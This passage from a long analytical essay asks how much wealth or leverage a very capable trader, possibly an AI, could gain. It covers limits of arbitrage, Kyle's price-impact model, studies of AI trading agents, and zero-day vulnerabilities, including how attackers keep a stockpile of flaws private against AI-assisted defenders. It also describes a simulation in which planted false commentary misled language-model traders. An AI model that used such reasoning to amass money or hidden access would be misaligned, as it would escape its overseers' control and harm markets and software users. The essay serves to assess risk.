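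On 17 August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and investors everywhere rushed into safer, easier-to-sell assets. MacKenzie argues that imitation made the damage much worse. LTCM's profits had drawn other banks and funds into similar positions, and the Royal Dutch trade was already well known. When some of these traders had to sell, prices moved against the others, who then had to sell as well.

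LTCM assumed correlations of 0.3 in its risk analyses to be safe, although the past correlations between its main positions were 0.1 or lower. Nothing in the real economy linked an oil company's shares to the Italian bond market, but by 1998 many of the same investors owned both. The price gap between Royal Dutch and Shell widened, LTCM lost money on it, and a group of banks had to rescue the fund. In October 2004, six years later, the two companies announced that they would merge their shares, and the prices converged sharply, as LTCM had bet they would.

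### Why the money leaves when the trade is best

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) had described much of this mechanism the year before. Most people who understand a specialised trade don't have enough money to make it on a large scale, so they manage other people's. Their clients can't judge the trade, so they judge the manager by results.

In a scaled-up version of their numerical example, an asset will certainly be worth $100 million in the end. Pessimistic noise traders put in only $70 million and arbitrageurs add $20 million of their clients' money, so the asset sells for $90 million. Then the noise traders become more pessimistic and reduce their investment to $60 million. If the arbitrageurs still had $20 million, the price would fall to $80 million.

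But they don't, because they have lost money on the position and some clients have left. Shleifer and Vishny assume that the funds shrink by 1.2 percent for every 1 percent the trade loses. If *p* is the new price and *F* the arbitrageurs' remaining money, both in millions of dollars, then

*p* = 60 + *F*

*F* = 20 × (1.2 × *p*/90 − 0.2)

which gives a price of about $76.4 million and leaves the arbitrageurs with $16.4 million. Anyone buying at the old price was sure of an 11 percent gain. At the new one the sure gain is 31 percent, and yet the arbitrageurs are selling. Their share of the asset drops from 22.2 percent to 21.4 percent.

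It is reasonable for clients to withdraw money after a fund loses, because they can't tell whether the manager was unlucky or wrong, and managers keep their methods secret so that rivals won't copy them. The problem can arise even if nobody withdraws money. In the same example, if the chance of deeper gloom is above 35 percent, the arbitrageurs hold back some cash from the start, and the first price is lower too.

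*Slow Moving Capital* (Mitchell, Pedersen and Pulvino, 2007) examines three episodes in which specialised arbitrageurs lost a lot of capital. The arbitrageurs began selling just when their markets were short of buyers, and prices took months to recover.

### Gaps that never closed

In Shleifer and Vishny's example the asset always reaches its true value, but in real trades this isn't guaranteed. Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford (2002), in *Limited Arbitrage in Equity Markets*, collected 82 cases from 1985 to 2000 in which a company's market value was below that of its stake in a subsidiary, as 3Com's had been. In 30 percent of them, the link between the two companies ended before the gap closed.

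The cause was usually a takeover. In November 1999, an arbitrageur might have owned shares in Cordant Technologies and been short its subsidiary Howmet. When Cordant offered to buy the Howmet shares it didn't already own, Howmet's price jumped, and the arbitrageur would have lost 25 percent in a day. The deal also ended any chance of recovering the loss. The length of the wait was hard to predict too. Half of the cases ended within 92 days, but the longest lasted 2,796 days.

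A gap that closed on schedule could also ruin a trader. In December 1998 Creative Computers sold a fifth of its online auction company, Ubid, to the public and promised to distribute the rest. Mitchell and colleagues follow a hypothetical arbitrageur who entered on 9 December, borrowing as much as American rules allowed and hoping to make 45 percent in six months. The implied value of Creative Computers without its Ubid shares was minus $28 million that day and minus $766 million two weeks later.

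The arbitrageur's broker demanded more collateral four times, and each time the arbitrageur had to sell part of the position. The successive losses were 26, 84, 91 and 63 percent of whatever capital remained. What was left after that grew by 150 percent as the prices came together. Each original dollar had become

0.74 × 0.16 × 0.09 × 0.37 × 2.5 ≈ 0.01

In June 1999 Creative Computers distributed the shares, as promised, and the arbitrageur had lost 99 percent.

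### Covered interest parity: a gap that bank rules keep open

A similar failure has persisted since the 2008 financial crisis in currency trading, one of the largest markets in the world, so the problem is not confined to unusual parts of the stock market.

Covered interest parity is the rule that an investor should earn the same by lending dollars directly as by lending them through another currency with the exchange rate fixed in advance. Du, Tepper and Verdelhan (2017), in *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity*, write it as

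1 + *y*$ = (1 + *y*\*) × *S*/*F*

Here *y*$ is the safe interest rate in dollars and *y*\* is the safe rate in the other currency. *S* is the amount of foreign currency a dollar buys today, and *F* is the rate agreed today for changing the money back at the end.

Suppose dollars pay 2 percent for a year, yen pay nothing, and a dollar buys 100 yen. For the two sides to match, the forward rate *F* must be 100/1.02, or about 98.04 yen. If a bank agrees to 97.80 instead, a trader can borrow dollars at 2 percent, turn them into yen, hold the yen for a year and change them back for a return of 2.25 percent. The trader knows on the first day that the profit will be 25 basis points, or $2.5 million a year on $1 billion.

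For decades economists treated covered interest parity as one of the most reliable rules in finance. Du and colleagues found large and persistent departures from it in the major currencies that neither trading costs nor default risk could explain. Those who pay for the gap include European and Japanese pension funds and insurers that own American assets and want protection against a fall in the dollar. According to VoxEU, the failure of parity may make that protection more expensive.

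Banks could close the gap by lending more dollars this way, but rules introduced after the crisis require them to fund part of their total assets with shareholders' money, however safe the assets are. If the requirement is 3 percent and shareholders want a 10 percent return, the trade has to earn at least 0.03 × 0.10, or 30 basis points, to be worthwhile for the bank. The riskless 25 basis points in the example are less than that, so the gap remains.

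The timing of the gap is good evidence that such rules matter. Banks report their balance sheets at the end of each quarter, and Du and colleagues found that the gap was especially wide for contracts that would still be on the books on that day. Traders are just as observant at the end of a quarter as at other times, so inattention doesn't explain the wider gap. *Covered Interest Parity Deviations*, which examines data for 2010 to 2018, links movements in the gap around the end of the year to the rules for the very largest banks.

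### Which obstacles greater capability removes

More capable traders notice more and analyse it at lower cost, which helps with patterns such as inventory growth. Greater capability would have added almost nothing in the case of Palm, because the analysis was already in the business pages of newspapers. The table sorts the obstacles by whether a trader with far better judgement, but no more money or standing than anyone else, would still face them.

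| What keeps the gap open | Example | Would the better trader still face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few people have noticed | Inventory growth before 2002 | No |
| Working out the odds costs too much | Which parent companies will make a takeover bid | Much less |
| Nobody will lend the shares | Palm | Yes |
| Capital runs out first | Ubid, LTCM | Yes, though it could judge better how much to borrow |
| Rules make the position expensive to hold | Covered interest parity | Yes, if the rules apply to it |
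| There is no date for the payoff | Royal Dutch and Shell | Yes |

Mitchell and colleagues think that many gaps lasted because traders didn't know the odds (the second row), and that sixteen years of data were barely enough to estimate them. A good enough forecaster might have avoided Howmet and held on to the trades that worked.

Skill can also help somewhat in the lower rows. MacKenzie attributes part of Meriwether's success to knowing who owned which bonds and why. Meriwether's traders also spent a lot of time with the people at their bank who arranged loans of cash and securities, a job that others on Wall Street regarded as clerical. An able person can gain this kind of access, but it usually takes years and depends on other people's cooperation, since better analysis can't make an owner lend a share.

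### Could a capable trader fund itself?

One objection is that a very capable trader wouldn't need clients, because it could start small and reinvest its winnings. Shleifer and Vishny agree that traders whose money doesn't depend on last year's results can buy more as a gap widens, and that enough of them would undo the effect. In simulations by De Jong and colleagues, a trader who never had to stop early lost money on none of the completed trades, which suggests how valuable this independence is.

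However, building a fortune this way is slow. LTCM's investors earned 43 percent after fees in 1995 and 41 percent in 1996. Even at 40 percent a year, $1 million takes about twenty years to become $1 billion. LTCM couldn't sustain that rate for five years, partly because its success showed others where to look. A much better trader might grow faster, but it would also have to hide what it was doing from the people it traded with.

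Managers with superior ability can still find it hard to raise money from clients. A good manager could offer to cover the clients' losses in return for a larger share of the profits. Shleifer and Vishny doubt that this would work, because managers can't pay for really large losses, and bad managers can offer the same terms and hope to get lucky. They expect funds with long records to do better than new ones, because their clients are slower to leave, but even a genius needs years to build such a record.

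A self-funded trader would find some of these gaps more useful than others. Its money would not have brought many more Palm shares onto the market. In currencies it could lend its own dollars and collect the 25 basis points, if banks would deal with it, but it would earn only slightly more than in a savings account. The Royal Dutch trade would suit it best, but a 10 percent gap that takes five years to close yields about 2 percent a year without borrowing. If the trader borrowed to increase that return, it would again depend on lenders who can demand their money at the worst moment.

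So the objection answers the fear of client withdrawals but does little to address the other reasons these price gaps persist. It also holds only if the trader has already made its first fortune elsewhere. To make that fortune quickly, the trader would need to profit within days from shares that anyone can buy and sell.

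## A private forecasting edge: how much money the stock market can yield

A trader that knew tomorrow's closing price for every American share could bet on ordinary shares and collect within a day, so it would hardly be troubled by the obstacles that kept the price gaps at Palm and Royal Dutch open. That doesn't necessarily mean it would soon own everything.

It wouldn't, because its own orders would move prices against it. Economists call this price impact, and the standard model of it is simple enough to work through by hand.

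### Hiding among the noise traders

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, described a market with three kinds of participant: an informed trader who knows something about what a share will turn out to be worth, noise traders who buy and sell at random, and market makers who set the price and take the other side of everyone's orders. The market makers don't want to sell cheaply to someone who knows good news is coming, but they see only the total of all orders, so they can't distinguish the informed trader's orders from those of the noise traders, which Kyle called "camouflage".

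Market makers protect themselves by treating any surplus of buying as a possible sign of good news. Let *p*₀ be the price before trading, *x* the informed trader's order and *u* the noise traders' combined order. The market makers set

price = *p*₀ + *λ* × (*x* + *u*)

where *λ* is the price impact of one share. If the informed trader expects the share to be worth *v*, it expects a profit of

*x* × (*v* − *p*₀ − *λx*)

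because the noise orders average out to zero. This is largest when *x* = (*v* − *p*₀) / 2*λ*. At that point the trader's own buying has closed half of the gap between price and value. Buying more would raise the cost of the whole order by more than the extra shares would bring in.

Competition keeps the market makers from making money on average, so they choose *λ* to win just enough from the noise traders to cover what they lose to the informed one. This gives

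*λ* = *f* / 2*n*

average profit = ½ × *f* × *n*

Here *f* is the standard deviation of the trader's forecast, which measures how far it typically lies from the current price, and *n* is the standard deviation of the noise traders' combined order. Kyle showed that this is the only solution in which both sides follow straight-line rules. *The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium* (2026) proves that there are no other solutions.

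Suppose a share costs $100 today and its value tomorrow has a standard deviation of $2. The noise traders' combined order has a standard deviation of 100,000 shares. One trader has perfect foresight. Another trader's forecasts have a correlation of only 0.1 with the true value, so they stay close to today's price, with a standard deviation of 20 cents. The table shows how each would do as the only informed trader in the market.

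| | Correlation of 0.1 | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the forecast | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| Price rise for every 10,000 shares bought | 1 cent | 10 cents |
| Standard deviation of the trader's order | 100,000 shares | 100,000 shares |
| Average profit a day | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The weak forecaster explains only 1 percent of the variation in the share's value (0.1 squared), while the perfect one explains all of it. Yet perfect foresight earns only ten times as much. Both traders order about the same number of shares, because that is how many the noise traders' orders can hide. The better-informed trader makes more on each share, but market makers who expect to face such a trader also move the price ten times as far in response to an order of the same size.

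The factor of ten assumes that the market makers know how good the trader is. If they mistook the perfect forecaster for the weak one, they would still raise the price by only 1 cent for every 10,000 shares, and the perfect forecaster would make $1 million a day on average, a hundred times the weak forecaster's profit. But its orders would typically be ten times as large as the noise traders', and only $10,000 of its daily profit would come from them. The market makers would lose the other $990,000. They would surely notice and change their prices before long, so a trader who secretly became much better at forecasting would earn the extra profit only until then.

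Kyle also let trading continue through the day. The informed trader then places its orders gradually, and when trading is continuous, its average profit doubles to *f* × *n*. By the close, the price reflects everything the trader knew.

### What the market's private information is worth

In the model, if market makers break even, informed traders' gains equal noise traders' losses, which suggests a way to measure how much informed traders make in practice. Kadan and Manela (2026), in *The Value of Information*, used this approach to estimate the value of all the private information in American share trading.

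Noise traders lose money when their own orders push the price up as they buy or down as they sell. To calculate the losses, you would multiply each price change by the noise orders that came with it and add up the results, but nobody can see which orders are noise. Kadan and Manela instead use total orders, which anyone can observe. This gives almost the same answer because informed traders hide by spreading their orders smoothly over time, while noise orders jump about, so over a short enough interval nearly all the joint movement of prices and orders comes from the noise. If buyers' orders exceed sellers' by 2,000 shares in a minute and the price rises by 3 cents, that minute adds $60 to the estimated losses.

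Kadan and Manela estimated the value of private information minute by minute for 8,300 American companies from September 2003 to December 2024. It was worth $13,700 a day for the average company, or about $3.5 million a year. For the median company it was worth about $1 million a year, and for Tesla roughly ten times the average. The value more than tripled on days when a company reported its earnings.

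In total, the information was worth 0.04 percent of the market's value each year. Siblis Research's *Total market value of the U.S. stock market* (2026) puts that value at $78.7 trillion at the end of September 2026. At the same rate, the information would now be worth about $31 billion a year, shared among all informed traders.

*The Value of Information from Sell-side Analysts* (Lv, 2024) estimates the value of seeing brokers' research reports two days before publication. For reports on an average company among the hundred or so largest, it was at least $6.89 million a year, or roughly $690 million for the whole group. The estimate uses an earlier and rougher measure from *Liquidity and the strategic value of information* (Kadan and Manela, 2025), which divides the variance of a share's value by its price impact.

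The 0.04 percent figure is far below what investors spend trying to beat the market. Over the same years, they paid an average of 0.50 percent of the market's value a year in extra costs for active management, meaning funds and trading that aim for above-market returns. In 2024 this came to $135 billion. Kadan and Manela call the mismatch a puzzle because clients seem to pay far more for superior information than anyone could earn from it. Most of the more than a dozen explanations they consider either leave the gap in place or widen it. For instance, if market makers keep some of the noise traders' losses, even less is left for informed traders.

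Clients may be overpaying, as many economists had long suspected. But the gap between the fees and the estimated value of the information could also mean that the estimate misses something. If the information were worth as much as the fees, 0.50 percent of the market's value a year, it would be worth about $390 billion a year today.

### Why a better forecaster might earn more

Kadan and Manela's figure covers the information that traders have now, as inferred from market makers' prices. Market makers set price impact according to how well informed they think their customers are, so a forecaster who knew much more than today's traders would not face the same limit.

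Their data allow a rough guess at how much higher the limit would be for someone who foresaw the whole of each price change, including the part caused by news. The correlation between a share's price changes and its orders averages only about 0.3, because much of the movement comes from public news that was not in anyone's orders beforehand. In Kyle's continuous model, that trader could earn up to 1/0.3 times as much as all informed traders earn today, or about $105 billion a year for American shares. The calculation applies one average correlation to every company. It also assumes that noise traders would keep trading as before while their losses tripled, which they probably wouldn't.

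The measure counts what noise traders lose because prices move against them as they trade, but it also leaves out what some of them lose by reliably picking the wrong shares. Kadan and Manela cite a study of every trade in Taiwan from 1995 to 1999, in which individual investors' poor choices cost them 0.6 percent of the market's value a year, before commissions and taxes. In the United States, the shares that users of the trading app Robinhood bought most heavily each day then lagged by an average of 4.7 percent over the next 20 trading days. Nobody knows whether such losses are large enough across the whole American market to explain the puzzle. If they are, a trader who takes the other side could win more, though it may have to wait weeks for its money and bear the risks of short selling.

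A newcomer would not capture all the profit available from forecasting the stock market, because it would have to take that profit from firms that already make their money this way.

### Medallion and the race for speed

The best-known private forecasting edge belongs to the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, the American firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. According to Whyte (2020), in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*, the fund had returned 66 percent a year before fees since its inception. The finance professor Bradford Cornell was "dumbfounded" by these returns and wrote a paper questioning how anyone could produce them, though some of his advisers on the paper were less sceptical. After fees, the fund returned 38.5 percent a year from the end of 1989 through 2006, according to a Bloomberg profile.

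Returns like these are percentages of a small sum, so they are a less serious problem for believers in efficient markets than they appear. Simons believed the algorithms would stop working if the fund grew too large. Fortune (2024) reports that Medallion stopped taking new client money in 1993 and removed everyone but employees in 2005. It paid out its profits every year, which held it to around $10 billion. At that size, a 66 percent return is $6.6 billion a year. BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box* puts its total profit at about $55 billion over 28 years, an average of about $2 billion a year.

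If Medallion had been able to reinvest its profits, $10 billion growing at 66 percent a year would have become about $1.6 trillion in ten years. Its managers knew the strategy best and had the most to gain from running more money with it, yet they chose to pay the profits out. They also ran larger funds for the public, which had double-digit losses in 2020 while Medallion gained 76 percent. The same firm, with the same scientists, apparently couldn't make the edge work on a larger scale.

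Medallion's edge has lasted far longer than most published ones. The fund was still earning enormous returns three decades after it started, and its methods stayed inside a company of about 300 people, so secrecy can evidently preserve a trading advantage for a long time. Presumably Renaissance kept replacing individual signals as they faded, so the lasting advantage may have been its ability to find new ones. The profits made the fund's owners billionaires but did not give them control of an army or a government.

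Speed is another private edge, and traders spend heavily on it. When public news changes what a share is worth, the fastest firms race to trade at the old price before anyone can withdraw it. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured these races using message records from the London Stock Exchange, which include the attempts that came too late. Shares in large British companies each had about one race a minute. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half of the smallest price step. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth around $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets. A newcomer could not win much of that by thinking better, because at these speeds the outcome depends mainly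 on cables, chips and how close the computers are to the exchange.

### What AI traders have earned so far

The most striking result in AI's favour comes from a simulation by the accounting researchers Ed deHaan, Suzie Noh, Chanseok Lee and Miao Liu, described in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025). Their "AI analyst" learned from data for 1980 to 1990 how 170 public variables related to later share returns. It then adjusted the real portfolios of about 3,300 American mutual funds between 1990 and 2020. Each quarter, it swapped shares it predicted would do badly for similar ones it predicted would do better, while keeping each fund's risk and number of holdings about the same.

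The human managers beat their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter. The AI analyst's changes added another $17.1 million per fund per quarter, and the AI outperformed 93 percent of the managers. The researchers spent a year looking for a mistake and didn't find one. The program relied mostly on simple variables, such as company size and trading volume, combined in complicated ways. DeHaan's explanation is that public information is expensive to use even when the data are free, much as Grossman and Stiglitz would have expected.

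But the simulation gave the tool to one fund at a time, in a past where nobody else had it. The American market was worth $16.9 trillion in 2005, so at Kadan and Manela's rate all its private information would have been worth about $6.8 billion a year. A hundred funds each earning an extra $17.1 million a quarter, or $68.4 million a year, would have taken all of it, and there were thousands of funds. Noh says much of the advantage would disappear if every investor had the tool. Half of the thirty years also fall before 2005, when published predictors worked much better than they do now.

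Language models have been much less impressive in tests on today's markets. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had them trade the shares of 56 large American companies in three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, a bear market in 2022, and a rising market in 2026. Every fifth trading day, the model received prices, indicators and recent headlines and replied with its orders. Wang calculated each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. None of the 91 runs, which covered six models, had a statistically significant alpha. The models favoured companies with good news, but the two that Wang tested without headlines earned just as much without them.

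Wang's benchmark also shows how easily a test can make an AI trader look better than it is. A simple rule for trading on headlines earned 32 basis points a trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, which let the rule trade at the closing price on news published that evening. With the correct publication times, it lost 6.7 basis points a trade. A model can also score well by recalling past prices from its training data. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, was given no data, yet its guesses about how shares had moved in 2022 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, because the answers were in its training data.

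These results are weak evidence about the strongest models. The six that Wang tested ranged from a small open model to mid-size commercial ones. They could not short stocks, held at most ten shares, and traded only large companies, where the published predictors had the least edge left. They also saw the kind of summary that any investor could buy. Two runs of the same model ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a real edge of one or two points a year would be very hard to detect.

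Agents trading live have done no better. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed two groups of AI agents that traded cryptocurrencies for their users. In the first, 3,505 accounts used real money to trade twelve joke currencies for three weeks. The median account lost about half its money, although a 2.3 percent fee on every trade must explain a good part of the loss. The second group traded a wider range of assets, mostly with pretend money at live prices. It profited on 41 percent of its trades, while comparable human traders profited on 50 percent.

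Barton and colleagues also gave 416 of the recorded situations to several frontier models and found no clear difference in the quality of their decisions. That is mild evidence that general ability doesn't help much with short-term bets when every model has the same information. Still, neither study let a top model collect its own data, write its own forecasting software and trade on the results for a year. A firm whose AI could do this well would have good reason to keep it secret, as Renaissance has, so we should expect published failures whether or not somebody has succeeded.

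People who run large computerised funds doubt that AI has changed much. In Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*, Amadeo Alentorn of Jupiter Asset Management says that the firm has been collecting data live for 20 years and that newcomers can't buy the data it uses to estimate trading costs. Chris Taylor, a researcher at a London trading firm, finds AI agents useful for carrying out ideas but poor at generating them, because their training text contains so few examples of good trading research. People at established firms like to believe that outsiders can't catch up, but the point about trading costs fits Kyle's model well, since a trader who knows its own price impact more accurately can choose a better size for its orders.

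### What happens when rivals upgrade too

The value of better forecasting also depends on who else has it. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models a market in which all investors see the same public records and each also has a private clue. Investors with more capable AI extract more from the records. Their trades move the price, and anyone can then infer part of what they worked out from the price. Upgrading to a more capable AI is therefore valuable only for what it adds beyond the price and the clue an investor already has.

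Shimao used a model to calculate how much an investor would gain by switching from a basic algorithm to an advanced one. As advanced AI spread through the market, the gain fell by more than half in a version of the model that can be solved exactly, and by 44 percent in a version where trained neural networks did the trading. Data on real companies show a similar but faint pattern. Adding current market prices and returns reduced the errors of a simple earnings-forecasting program by 0.60 percent, and those of a more sophisticated program by only 0.14 percent.

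Lopez-Lira and Tang's evidence from actual share prices also supports this, since returns from trading on GPT-4's reading of the news fell as language models spread. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, estimate that AI has already cut the half-life of a trading signal from between five and seven years to about 18 months. Their estimate comes from a model and simulations, so it deserves less weight than the share-price evidence.

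In Shimao's model, the gain shrinks because rivals buy the same upgrade. As long as one firm's AI stayed far ahead of the others, the firm's gain would be limited mainly by how much noise traders lose.

### Can a trader get around the limit?

The estimates so far cover only American shares, but a capable AI could trade in every market at once. According to SIFMA (2026), the American securities industry's trade association, the world's shares were worth $157.8 trillion at the end of 2025, and American shares made up 43.7 percent of that. At 0.04 percent of their value, private information about all the world's shares would be worth about $63 billion a year. Adding bonds, currencies and commodities might make the total several times larger. But trading in more markets doesn't remove the limit in any one of them. Medallion traded everything from soybean futures to French government bonds, and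 it still had to stay small.

A better understanding of how companies affect one another would not raise the total profit available. A forecaster might learn from one chipmaker's results that another's shares are too cheap, but Kadan and Manela show that their total already includes the profit from such connections, because it counts noise traders' losses in every share, whatever the informed trader's information was about.

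Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. An option can let a trader bet on a thousand shares for a small fraction of their price. This helps someone who is short of capital, but it does little to reduce price impact, because the firm that sells the option usually protects itself by trading the shares, and much of the order reaches the share market anyway. Options also have noise traders of their own, and there seem to be plenty. In 2021 trading firms paid five large American brokers $3.1 billion for sending them customers' orders, and about two thirds of that was for options. Derivatives therefore probably raise the limit on winnings by a good deal, although the winnings still have to come from other traders' losses.

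Compounding helps more with the problem of raising money than with the problem of size. If our perfect forecaster started with $1 million and earned 5 percent a day by picking shares that were about to jump, it would have $1 billion in about 142 trading days, or less than seven months. It would need no clients, and even its later orders would be small relative to the whole market. So a good enough forecaster could make the first fortune that a self-funded trader needs, and much faster than LTCM did.

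But the growth could not continue at that rate. At $10 billion, 5 percent a day is $500 million, or $126 billion a year, which exceeds the generous estimate of $105 billion for perfect foresight in American shares. From about that point, the trader's wealth would grow by a roughly constant amount each year instead of compounding. At $105 billion a year, the trader would need about 750 years to earn what the American stock market is worth today.

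That income is still roughly a tenth of what the United States spends each year on its armed forces, and it would pay for many computers and engineers. An AI or its owner might use the money to gain a lead in another area, though an unknown trader that won every day would attract attention from regulators and the firms losing to it.

The limit is weakest for a trader that can cause price movements as well as predict them. In the example of the $100 share, suppose the trader is about to release damaging news that it knows will cut the price to $50 tomorrow. If market makers expect an ordinary day and a perfect forecaster that only predicts prices, the trader does best by shorting 2.5 million shares. That pushes the price to $75 and earns about $62.5 million, compared with $100,000 on an average day.

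AI traders may be easy to exploit. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models traded a single stock alongside noise traders. With ordinary commentary, the models kept the price closer to its true value than noise traders alone did. In another version, every model read eight comments each round claiming that the stock's stated fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When only language models were trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Adding more models made the error worse because they all made the same mistake.

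The simulation made deception unusually easy. Every trader read the same false comments in every round, the comments specified which way to trade, and no one could check with the company. In a real market, other investors would profit from exposing the lie, and traders would be less likely to believe a source that had already spread a false story. An order 25 times the usual size just before a collapse would also be among the first things investigators examined.

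Moving prices by publishing true news would be harder to stop. A trader could short a company's shares and then publish a real flaw in its product, or bet on a company before announcing a discovery that makes it more valuable. Someone who could do this repeatedly might earn far more than a forecaster, because the size of the price movement would no longer depend on that day's events. But the profit would then come mainly from the ability to find the flaw or make the discovery.

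## Flaws in software and cryptography

A short seller who publishes a real flaw in a company's product makes money once, when the share price falls. If the flaw is in software, its finder may gain more by keeping it secret. It may let an outsider read the company's files, steal from its customers or stop its machines, and keep doing so for years if nobody else notices.

Security researchers call such a flaw a vulnerability. It is a zero-day if the software's maker doesn't know about it and so has had no days to fix it. An exploit is a working method for taking advantage of a vulnerability. An undiscovered vulnerability that would give an attacker access to an important system is a very pure example of a lever, and in 2026 AI models began to show how many such vulnerabilities there were.

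### How many flaws were waiting

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their code before attackers had anything similar. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

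Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. People, mostly at independent security firms, then checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,094, or 62 percent, were real and serious. If the same share of the rest are real and serious, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in code that much of the internet relies on.

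These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that somebody will already have taken any large gain. They overstate the number of unused opportunities, though, because criminals or spy agencies may have secretly known about some of the flaws, and many flaws are hard to exploit in practice.

It is less clear how much of this was due to a better searcher. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, treats exploiting a known flaw and finding a new one as separate skills. On about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

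The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. At 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were searching much harder as well as using a better tool. One startup found that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

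The maintainers of curl, a widely used networking tool, had already run several AI scanners over its code before Mythos Preview arrived. The new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Code that people have searched this hard seems close to efficient relative to Mythos Preview, though a stronger model might still find more flaws.

If older models could have found most of the Glasswing flaws, the argument from efficiency looks weaker. It would mean that the tools were already for sale but few people had paid to run them on the code.

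### How long a found flaw stays private

Before AI changed the search for software flaws, the best evidence on how long they stay private came from people who had kept some secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the American research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 undisclosed flaws and their exploits from 2002 to 2016. Almost 40 percent were still unknown to the public. Flaws stayed private for 6.9 years on average, but a quarter became public within 18 months and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The study found no characteristic of a flaw that indicated in advance how long it would stay private.

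Federal Times reported that building a working exploit took a median of 22 days. That work, on top of finding the flaw, typically gave years of possible access. According to G5 Cyber Security's *Zero-Day Facts of Life Revealed in RAND Study*, others would find only 5.7 percent of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found that rediscovery was more common. Overall, somebody else independently found 12.7 percent of the flaws in their data. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017, and 21.9 percent for the Android phone system in 2016 and 2017. (These are revised figures, because Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes in the first version.)

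The two studies differ mainly because they started from different flaws. Ablon and Bogart asked how much of a secret collection became public, while Herr and colleagues asked how often somebody else had also found a disclosed flaw. People outside the secret trade can by definition find disclosed flaws, but a secret collection includes some that they never will. Chrome and Android also attract many researchers, who often look in the same places at the same time. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in those two products came within a month of the first disclosure.

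The percentages also measure different things, since 5.7 percent is the loss per year and 12.7 percent is the total share of flaws that more than one party found.

Neither study could measure rediscoveries that were kept secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government stockpiles worry most about rival spies secretly finding the same flaw, and that RAND's data show only how often flaws become public. The RAND collection was also small and perhaps unusual.

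In both studies, the rate depends on how much others search compared with how much there is to find. Suppose a program contains 1,000 equally well-hidden flaws, an attacker knows one, and the program's maker finds 60 in a year. The attacker's flaw has a 6 percent chance of being among those 60. Conversely, if the maker finds 60 flaws in a year and these include 6 percent of an attacker's private collection, the program probably contains about 1,000. Real flaws are not equally well hidden, and people tend to find the same easy ones, so the true total would probably be higher than this estimate. RAND's low rate was therefore an early hint that there were many flaws to find.

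### Keeping ten flaws at once

A large operation may need many flaws, because different targets run different software. Suppose an attacker needs ten, and others have a 6 percent chance of finding each one within a year. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them stay private for the year is

0.94^10 ≈ 0.54

If the yearly chance of discovery is 50 percent, it becomes

0.5^10 ≈ 0.001

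The 6 percent figure is a favorable assumption for the attacker. If the risk were the same every year, an average life of 6.9 years would mean a yearly loss of about 13 percent, and the chance of keeping all ten would be about 0.25.

AI-assisted search by defenders could push the rate towards the higher figure. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. If everyone who might find the attacker's flaws sped up tenfold, ten years' worth of searching would fit into one, and the yearly chance of discovery would rise from 6 percent to

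1 − 0.94^10 ≈ 46 percent

This assumes that the faster search is as likely to find the flaws the attacker holds as any others. An attacker with a better model than the defenders might hold flaws that the defenders can't find. With the same model, the attacker would tend to find the same flaws as the defenders and lose them sooner. The ten flaws would also no longer be independent, since a company that bought a new model might find several of them in the same week.

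An attacker who needs only one of the ten is much better off. Even at 50 percent a year, the chance that at least one stays private is 99.9 percent after one year and about 27 percent after five.

Attackers can also replace the flaws they lose. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* compares them to a supermarket, which has to replace its bread more often than its salted herring. Someone who wants to keep 100 working flaws must find about 6 new ones a year at the lower rate and 50 at the higher one. That would exhaust a small team of human experts, but perhaps not an AI. Renaissance seems to have kept its trading edge in a similar way, by finding new signals as the old ones faded. Finding new flaws gets harder as defenders work through the code, unless programmers add flaws as fast as defenders remove them.

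### Why so many flaws were left

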